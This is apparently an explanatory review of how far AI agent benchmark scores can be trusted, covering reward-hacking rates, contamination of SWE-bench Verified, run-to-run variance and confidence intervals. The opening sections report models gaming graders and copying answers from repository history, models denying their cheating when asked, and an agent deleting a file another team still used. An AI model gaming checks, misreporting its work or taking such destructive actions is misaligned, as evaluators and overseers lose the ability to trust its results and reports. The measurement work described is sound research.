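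Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but different later training, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

A model that never cheated on these tasks may still cheat on harder ones. When Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly and left the shortcuts unchanged, the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model.

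Thaman also tested a more secure environment, which limited file access, checked each step and protected the grader. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. So removing the shortcuts didn't make the tasks noticeably harder to solve honestly.

Several news articles in December 2026, including Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

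| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX's AI division) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The comparison is with other companies' models, so it doesn't show that cheating has declined over time. With 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too wide to be chance. Gray Swan's definition is also broad enough to include harmful actions that don't involve fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

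OWE-Bench offers some independent support. Of its 38 exploit attempts, 33 came from four models, none of them made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Cole and colleagues' counts imply that the six OpenAI and Anthropic models together made at most three attempts in 1,248 runs. Dreadnode's results for earlier models look very different. Under the baseline prompt, Anthropic's models attempted to cheat in 44.2% of runs and Google's in 21.7%. Under the severe prompt, each company's models did so in 6.5% of runs. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on the test and its instructions.

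It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI and Dreadnode both found no clear trend, but NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

A score can become uninformative even when the agent doesn't cheat during the run. After SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug repairs from public Python projects, was released in August 2024, developers routinely reported scores on it when announcing models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped doing so. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

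OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found 59.4% of them faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had other faults.

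That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem but failed all of these would score about 84%. The leading models were already near that limit, so much of any further gain would have had to come from guessing what the tests required, or from already knowing it.

OpenAI found signs of *contamination*, which happens when a model's training data include the problems or solutions from a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter.

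OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test how much GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized, prompting each model for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. Gemini reproduced one repair from the task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, a separate judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

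The two faults make each other worse. If a test rejects correct repairs for not using a name the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the original repair has an advantage over one that has only diagnosed the bug. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

Agents could also find answers during the test. With the coding model IQuest-Coder, agents copied answers from the repository's history, which still contained the later official fix. CAISI's audit found a few related cases. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the history, though never at the official fix for its own task, and o3 twice solved a task after looking up a newer version of the software online. NIST points out that the SWE-bench leaderboard publishes the logs of submitted runs, so outsiders could check how much the history loophole had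 affected the results.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete repair. But the newer benchmark has the same problem with repository history. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a finding from DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, that 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro used that history. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

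Other developers have written new tasks instead of collecting old repairs. DeepSWE's developers advertise it as free of contamination. Specialist engineers wrote the OWE-Bench tasks, and each file contains a marker string so that AI companies can filter it out of their training data. Such markers help only if the companies look for them, and a public benchmark that was clean at release can still become contaminated later.

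### What a log can and cannot show

A log is good evidence of visible conduct, such as opening a published solution or editing a test. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases on programming tasks. Long logs are harder to judge, as the Dreadnode team found. Automatic matches can also be misleading. In a security puzzle, for example, a command that reads a flag may be part of the intended attack. A sensible rule, described in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), is to treat every match as a lead until a person has checked it against the original source, and to record missing evidence as "unknown".

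Checking only the flagged runs won't reveal how many exploits the rules missed, so Thaman also read a random sample of 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if 6% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. That rate would be about as high as the average exploit rate the rules detected.

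A model's own account of what it did is less reliable than a record of its actions. METR found in 2025 that models disavowed cheating when asked about it. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Written reasoning is somewhat more useful but incomplete. In Thaman's study, the models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, so an auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

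Memorized answers are the main problem that log audits miss. If a model learned a repair in training and reproduces it during the test, the log looks much like that of an honest solution. Flags are easier to trace because they are arbitrary strings. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) sorts passes by where the flag first appears in the log. The agent earned the flag if the vulnerable program revealed it after a successful attack. If the flag appears only in the agent's own reasoning, with no evidence of an attack that produced it, the agent may have remembered it. No comparable check exists for bug repairs, because a competent programmer could write the same repair without having seen it before.

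Changing what agents can access gives more direct evidence of the effect on scores. NIST cites a test by the company Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all their tasks, with and without search of their pre-release copy of the web. The average score, on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling, differed by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), so search had little or no effect on the average. Neither experiment removes the effect of what a model already learned in training, because that requires new tasks that no model has seen.

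## How much scores move when the same test is repeated

An agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same benchmark, even if it never cheats. When researchers reran the test without changing anything, overall scores typically moved by one to three percentage points, and results on single tasks often flipped between success and failure. Differences in computing resources and changes to live websites can move scores further.

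### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 bug repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym.

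They also used two *temperature* settings, zero and the one that the model's developer recommends. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token. They ran each of the 12 resulting setups ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The table gives each setup's average score, with the standard deviation of its ten scores in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
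|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within a setup, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. That gap tends to grow with the number of repeats, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how much a single score will vary. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median here, two single evaluations of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise if each score comes from one run per task. Larger differences don't have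 this problem. For example, Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

Results on individual tasks were much less stable than the overall scores. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With five attempts at each task, it would therefore be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with mixed results on 27.1%.

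The overall score stays fairly steady because lucky successes and unlucky failures largely cancel out over 500 tasks. The same thing happens on other benchmarks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding model's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five repeats, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some repeats and failed in others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents speed up software. Over three rounds, an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, but some in the middle changed places.

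Scores on a single task can move much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This case was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how much scores usually move.

Strong agents' scores tend to vary less between runs, since an agent that almost always succeeds has little room to do better or worse. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks and reported a score of 90.8 ± 1.8%, a small spread for so few tasks.

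### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the table's six comparisons, even though a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely token and so should always produce the same text from the same input. The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero in four of the comparisons, but those increases may be chance, because ten repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

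The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type and number of processors, and on how many requests the server handles together (the *batch size*). This usually doesn't change the text, but when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks.

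*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that a model's outputs could differ between them even at temperature zero. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the differences. But an evaluator who uses a model over the internet can't control any of these settings. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies the main cause as batch size, which changes with how busy the server is.

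A small difference matters more for an agent than for a model that gives a short answer, because every token becomes input for everything that follows. At the recommended temperature, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs in nano-agent first differed at the fifth token. At temperature zero, the first difference came at the 56th token. In both cases, the runs split within the first 1% of their length.

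Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, which was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs used temperature zero, and their outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched one file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

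The example illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that those few words decided the outcome, since the two runs could have diverged again at any later step. Nearly all runs diverge early, including many that end with the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect, but they haven't tested this.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score barely changed. Evaluators who use temperature zero to make results reproducible may therefore understate a model's ability, and their results may still vary between runs.

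### One task, 52 times

A company choosing an agent for one job can't average out the noise over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies this situation with a single task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has to improve it. The grader tests the result on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

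Researchers combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing could easily differ by more than the averages of the best and worst pairings did. Random error in the grading was about twenty times smaller. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

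Comparisons between pairings were unreliable when they used only a few runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the averages of three runs from each of two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, which is far too large to be chance over about 150 runs of each model, but the smaller model still won 28% of the time when they compared one run of each.

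Finding a good program takes far fewer runs than finding out which agent is better. Running the agent three times, rejecting any result that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as using the larger model did.

The study covers only one task, and its three scaffolds were the top scorers in an earlier comparison, so their scores were likely to be close. Differences between less evenly matched agents would be easier to detect.

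### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

An agent with a 60% success rate might solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or solve every task 60% of the time. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) distinguishes between these cases. It divides the variance in the results into two parts. One part, σ_b², comes from differences between tasks, since some are harder than others. The other, σ_w², comes from different results on the same task. The coefficient is the first part's share of the total:

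ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has an ICC of 1, and the agent that solves every task 60% of the time has an ICC of 0. Suppose a third agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time. Its success rate is also 60%. The variance between tasks is 0.16 and the average variance within a task is 0.08, so its ICC is 0.67.

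Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied this measure to questions that require searching and reasoning. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 50 from FRAMES, with 64 attempts per question for most models. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent as well as more capable.

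But their own variances imply that two attempts by GPT-4o at the same question had different outcomes about 9% of the time, compared with about 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-5 because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low mainly because its success rate hardly differed between questions, which made the first part of the formula small.

The ICC is more useful for comparing agents with similar success rates on the same questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first agent's results would differ between two attempts on about 13% of questions, and the second's on about 28%. Publishing these percentages directly would be clearer and would avoid the problem with GPT-4o.

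Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the scoring rather than the agents. Mustahsan and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if it took more than 120 seconds, and they used a language model as the grader without testing whether it gave the same verdict twice.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use images and software tools, measured how much scores vary from grading alone. Grading the same recorded runs three times gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Repeating the whole test three times, with the models in somewhat different settings, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the judge may account for a good part of the variation that people attribute to the agent.

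### Noise from the machinery

The score of an agent that runs programs also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had treated this amount as a strict limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

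Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than chance would explain.

Tripling the resource limit cut errors to 2.1% but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before.

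A tight memory limit can favour one model over another even when both take a reasonable approach. In one task that requires statistical modelling, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the statistical code themselves and need much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but has not measured this.

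Repeating a test on the same computers doesn't remove this kind of error, because every repeat has the same resource limits. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the point at which a container is shut down. Until they do, it advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

The timing of screenshots also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues note that desktop agents usually wait two or three seconds between an action and the next screenshot, which gives the application time to respond. When they cut the delay to less than 30 milliseconds, the agent could receive a screenshot taken before a dialog box had opened. They also found that some widely used tools passed on keyboard and mouse input incorrectly.

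Some runs never finish, and how an evaluator counts them affects the result. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs of many agent setups on four tasks. In 42% of setup-task combinations, some runs finished and others didn't, so a ranking based only on finished runs depends partly on which runs finished. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

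### When the websites change

When a test is repeated a year later, the score may also differ because the benchmark itself has changed. Some OSWorld tasks originally used live websites, and many of the benchmark's graders checked for particular elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They report that this lowered the UI-TARS agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

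The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so they could have lowered UI-TARS's score by 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all of them. It is safer to treat 28 points as the maximum loss. On the full benchmark of 369 tasks, the same faults could lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points. Running the agent ten times on the same day wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would have failed the broken tasks every time.

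XLANG Lab, the group at the University of Hong Kong that built OSWorld, released a repaired version in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some sites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the download button that a task required. The team made several kinds of repair:

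- Graders checked a page's address where possible, instead of its code.
- Tasks likely to change again received a warning label.
- Tasks on heavily protected sites moved to similar sites that were easier to reach.
- Booking tasks got longer date ranges, so that they would not expire as quickly.

These repairs slowed the decay but did not stop it. In a later review, Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks still relied on live data from the internet. The repairs also made old and new scores harder to compare. The July update had changed most of the task instructions, and XLANG Lab had changed another 10% since then. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise even if the agents have not improved. Eight tasks that use Google Drive remained so unreliable that most evaluators leave them out, and the OSWorld website has a notice about them.

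*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 new, longer tasks and replaces the live services they need with 31 websites that run on the evaluator's own machines, so a site's layout can't change unexpectedly and every run can start with the same accounts and messages. The benchmark also has dated releases. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, names the release of June 24, 2026, which includes the task files, the virtual machine and the websites, so others can rebuild the same environment later.

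Even this doesn't keep every part of the test the same, because language models still play the user in some tasks and decide about 12% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same Qwen model as the user, the judge and the agent. Another evaluator could use the same release with a different judge, so anyone publishing a score should name the judge as well as the release.

### Repeating old tasks and predicting new ones

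Repeating fixed tasks shows how consistently an agent does those tasks, not how well it would do on new ones, which can be much more uncertain. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 made 64 attempts at each of 26 questions. Repeating the whole experiment with the same questions would probably move the average by no more than about 1.5 points. But Mustahsan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 28.1% to 60.4% for GPT-5's success rate on questions of this kind. The interval is so wide because there are only 26 questions, and no number of further attempts at them would narrow it much.

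Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested this with their flight-delay programs. The agents had tuned the programs on flights from 2006, and the original scores came from other flights in the same year. On a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than that code. Within a pairing, the scores for the two years were only loosely related (rank correlation 0.38), so a program that beat another on the 2006 flights would often lose to it on the 2007 flights.

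## How to calculate and report uncertainty

The right error bar for a benchmark score depends on which tasks the score is meant to describe. For the same runs of the same agent, the margin of error can be less than one percentage point for the benchmark's own tasks and almost four points for the wider set of tasks they represent.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Take Bjarnason and colleagues' result for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, an average of 63.5% over ten evaluations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Suppose someone had evaluated this agent only once, with one run per task. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If the 500 tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, it is

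SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.635 × 0.365 / 500) ≈ 0.0215,

or 2.15 percentage points. This figure combines two kinds of luck: which tasks ended up in the benchmark, and how each run happened to go. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which comes only from the runs because the tasks never changed. The squares of independent errors add up, so the choice of tasks contributes √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.85 points.

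Averaging over ten runs per task divides the run part by √10 but leaves the task part as it was.

| What the score describes | Standard error, one run per task | Standard error, ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| The wider set of similar tasks | 2.15 points | 1.9 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. With ten runs per task, that is ±3.7 points for the wider set of tasks. For the 500 tasks alone, the interval is ±0.8 points. It uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the spread is estimated roughly, from only ten scores.

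Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the narrower interval, which reflects only the variation between runs, is wrong for most benchmarks because people care about the underlying ability rather than the particular tasks. The exceptions are tasks that matter in themselves, such as an important open problem in mathematics. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for reporting the narrower interval.

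The wider interval also has a weakness, because those 500 bug repairs come from 12 Python projects and are not a random sample of all the bugs that programmers face. Milletarì and Kundu call independent draws a modelling assumption and warn that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Both intervals are useful if the labels make clear which is which. NIST guidance from 2026 similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from a broader measure of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

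Counting every run as a separate task gives an interval that is too narrow for the wider set of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator can calculate each task's success rate, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks.

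To estimate only the run-to-run variance of the overall score, Wang recommends using the results of individual tasks instead of the spread of a few overall scores. If a task has c successes in k runs, the estimated variance of its result in a single run is c(k − c) / (k(k − 1)). Adding these variances over all N tasks and dividing by N² gives the run-to-run variance of the overall score. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate based only on the five overall scores.

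### Wald and Wilson intervals

The usual interval for a success rate takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. Statisticians call it the *Wald interval*:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an agent succeeds in all three of its runs, p̂ is 1 and the term under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That implies the agent can never fail, but an agent that fails one time in five would still succeed in all three runs about half the time.

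The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working backwards. For each possible true rate, it asks how much the results of n runs would typically vary, and keeps the rates for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For three successes in three runs, z²/n is 3.84/3, or 1.28. The centre is (1 + 0.64) / 2.28 = 0.72, and the half-width is (1.96 / 2.28) × √(3.84 / 36) = 0.28. The interval therefore runs from 44% to 100%.

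| Result | Wald | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

With 500 results and a rate of 63.5%, the two methods differ by only about 0.1 points, so the choice matters mainly for single tasks and small benchmarks.

D'Oro and colleagues compared Wald and Wilson intervals in a simulation based on about 19,500 DigiWorld configurations. They estimated a plausible true success rate for each configuration, simulated new runs at that rate and checked how often each type of interval contained it. With three runs per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

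The Wald interval's average coverage is only 25% because the models nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. Under the simulation's assumptions, all three runs would have the same outcome in about 74% of sets, which gives a Wald interval of zero width that misses the true rate. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the Wald interval would contain that rate 75% of the time. The Wilson interval's 95% coverage is also an average. With three runs and a true rate of 20%, its coverage is about 90%.

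A separate simulation supports using the Wilson interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, generated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. A simple bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, also fell short on small sets, while the Wilson interval came close to its stated coverage.

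### Why tasks from one app are not independent

If an agent can't find the contact list in the payment app, it will fail every task that needs a contact. Ten such tasks therefore give less information about its general ability than ten tasks from ten different apps. A confidence interval calculated as if the ten tasks were independent will be too narrow.

Survey researchers measure this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

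design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether this formula works in practice, using published results for 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified. With 20 tasks from each of two code repositories and a ρ of 0.037, the design effect is 1.70. The standard error should therefore be √1.70, or about 1.3, times as large as for 40 tasks chosen at random. The measured increase was 1.25 times for the median agent, which makes those 40 tasks worth about 26 random ones.

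The correlation can be much stronger when problems share a template. When Qiu tested a model on 100 maths problems made from only ten templates, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for problems from 100 templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A phone benchmark that generates many variants of the same request could have the same problem if its evaluator treats each variant as an independent task.

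### The hierarchical bootstrap, step by step

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results already collected and measuring how much the score changes. D'Oro and colleagues propose a version that follows the structure of a varied benchmark, in which apps contain task templates, templates have configurations, and each configuration has one or more runs.

1. Work out the success rate for each app, then average the apps. In DigiWorld, the e-commerce app with 58 templates counts as much as the music app with 14.
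2. Within each app, draw as many templates as it has, with replacement. The payment app has 27, so a new sample also has 27, but some templates appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Within each chosen template, resample the values of every factor that varied, such as the stored data and the colour theme.
4. Within each resulting configuration, resample the runs.
5. Recalculate the overall score, and repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval.

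The apps stay fixed because D'Oro and colleagues regard them as deliberately chosen, not randomly sampled. The interval therefore applies to other tasks in these 15 apps, but not to tasks in other apps.

The method was tested in a simulation with 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations too raised this to 56%, and also resampling the templates raised it to 95%.

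These results depend on how much the templates differ in difficulty. The main simulation used a standard deviation of 0.25 between the success rates of templates in the same app, which was estimated from real DigiWorld results. In an appendix, D'Oro and colleagues report other simulations with ten templates per app and smaller differences between templates.

| Standard deviation between templates | Coverage, runs only | Coverage, all levels |
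|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (main simulation) | 17% | 95% |
| 0.08 | 60% | 100% |
| None | 86% | 100% |

Coverage of 100% instead of 95% means the intervals are wider than they need to be. In the simulation with no differences, the full method gave an interval 6.1 points wide, when less than 2 points would have been enough. One cause is that resampling the templates and then the runs counts the luck of the runs twice, because a template's observed success rate already includes it. This double counting probably also explains much of the rise from 17% to 56%, since real differences between configurations were small in the main simulation.

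There is strong evidence for including the templates, but weaker support for resampling at every level. A simpler option is to resample only the templates and keep all the results for each one together. This avoids the double counting, but the intervals will be slightly too narrow if an app has few templates.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Checking whether two agents' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. This is particularly true if both agents attempted the same tasks. Task difficulty then shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the uncertainty cancels out in the difference. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task.

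Suppose two agents each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Agent A solves 325 (65%) and agent B solves 300 (60%). Both agents solve 255 of the tasks and both fail 130, while only A solves 70 and only B solves 45. If an evaluator ignores the fact that the agents attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.65 × 0.35/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500), or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead then runs from −1 to +11 points, so A might not be better.

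The paired calculation uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, then

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(115 − 25²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.021.

The interval is now from +0.8 to +9.2 points, which favours A. If each task is run several times, the same method applies to the difference between the two agents' success rates on each task. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

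The example is typical of real results. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. For two agents near 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task, this standard error is about 2.15 points, so a gap smaller than about 4.2 points could easily be chance.

Repeated runs help a paired comparison more than they help a single score. Pairing cancels out the task difficulty that both models share, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from random variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a clear result if an evaluator uses neither pairing nor repeated runs. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

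A paired comparison requires each agent's result on every task, so readers can't calculate it from two published averages. If the benchmark varies its configurations, both agents also need to run on the same ones, which evaluators can arrange, for example, by using the same random seeds.

Comparing many agents makes false positives more likely. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still find about two differences on average. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

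### How many runs to plan

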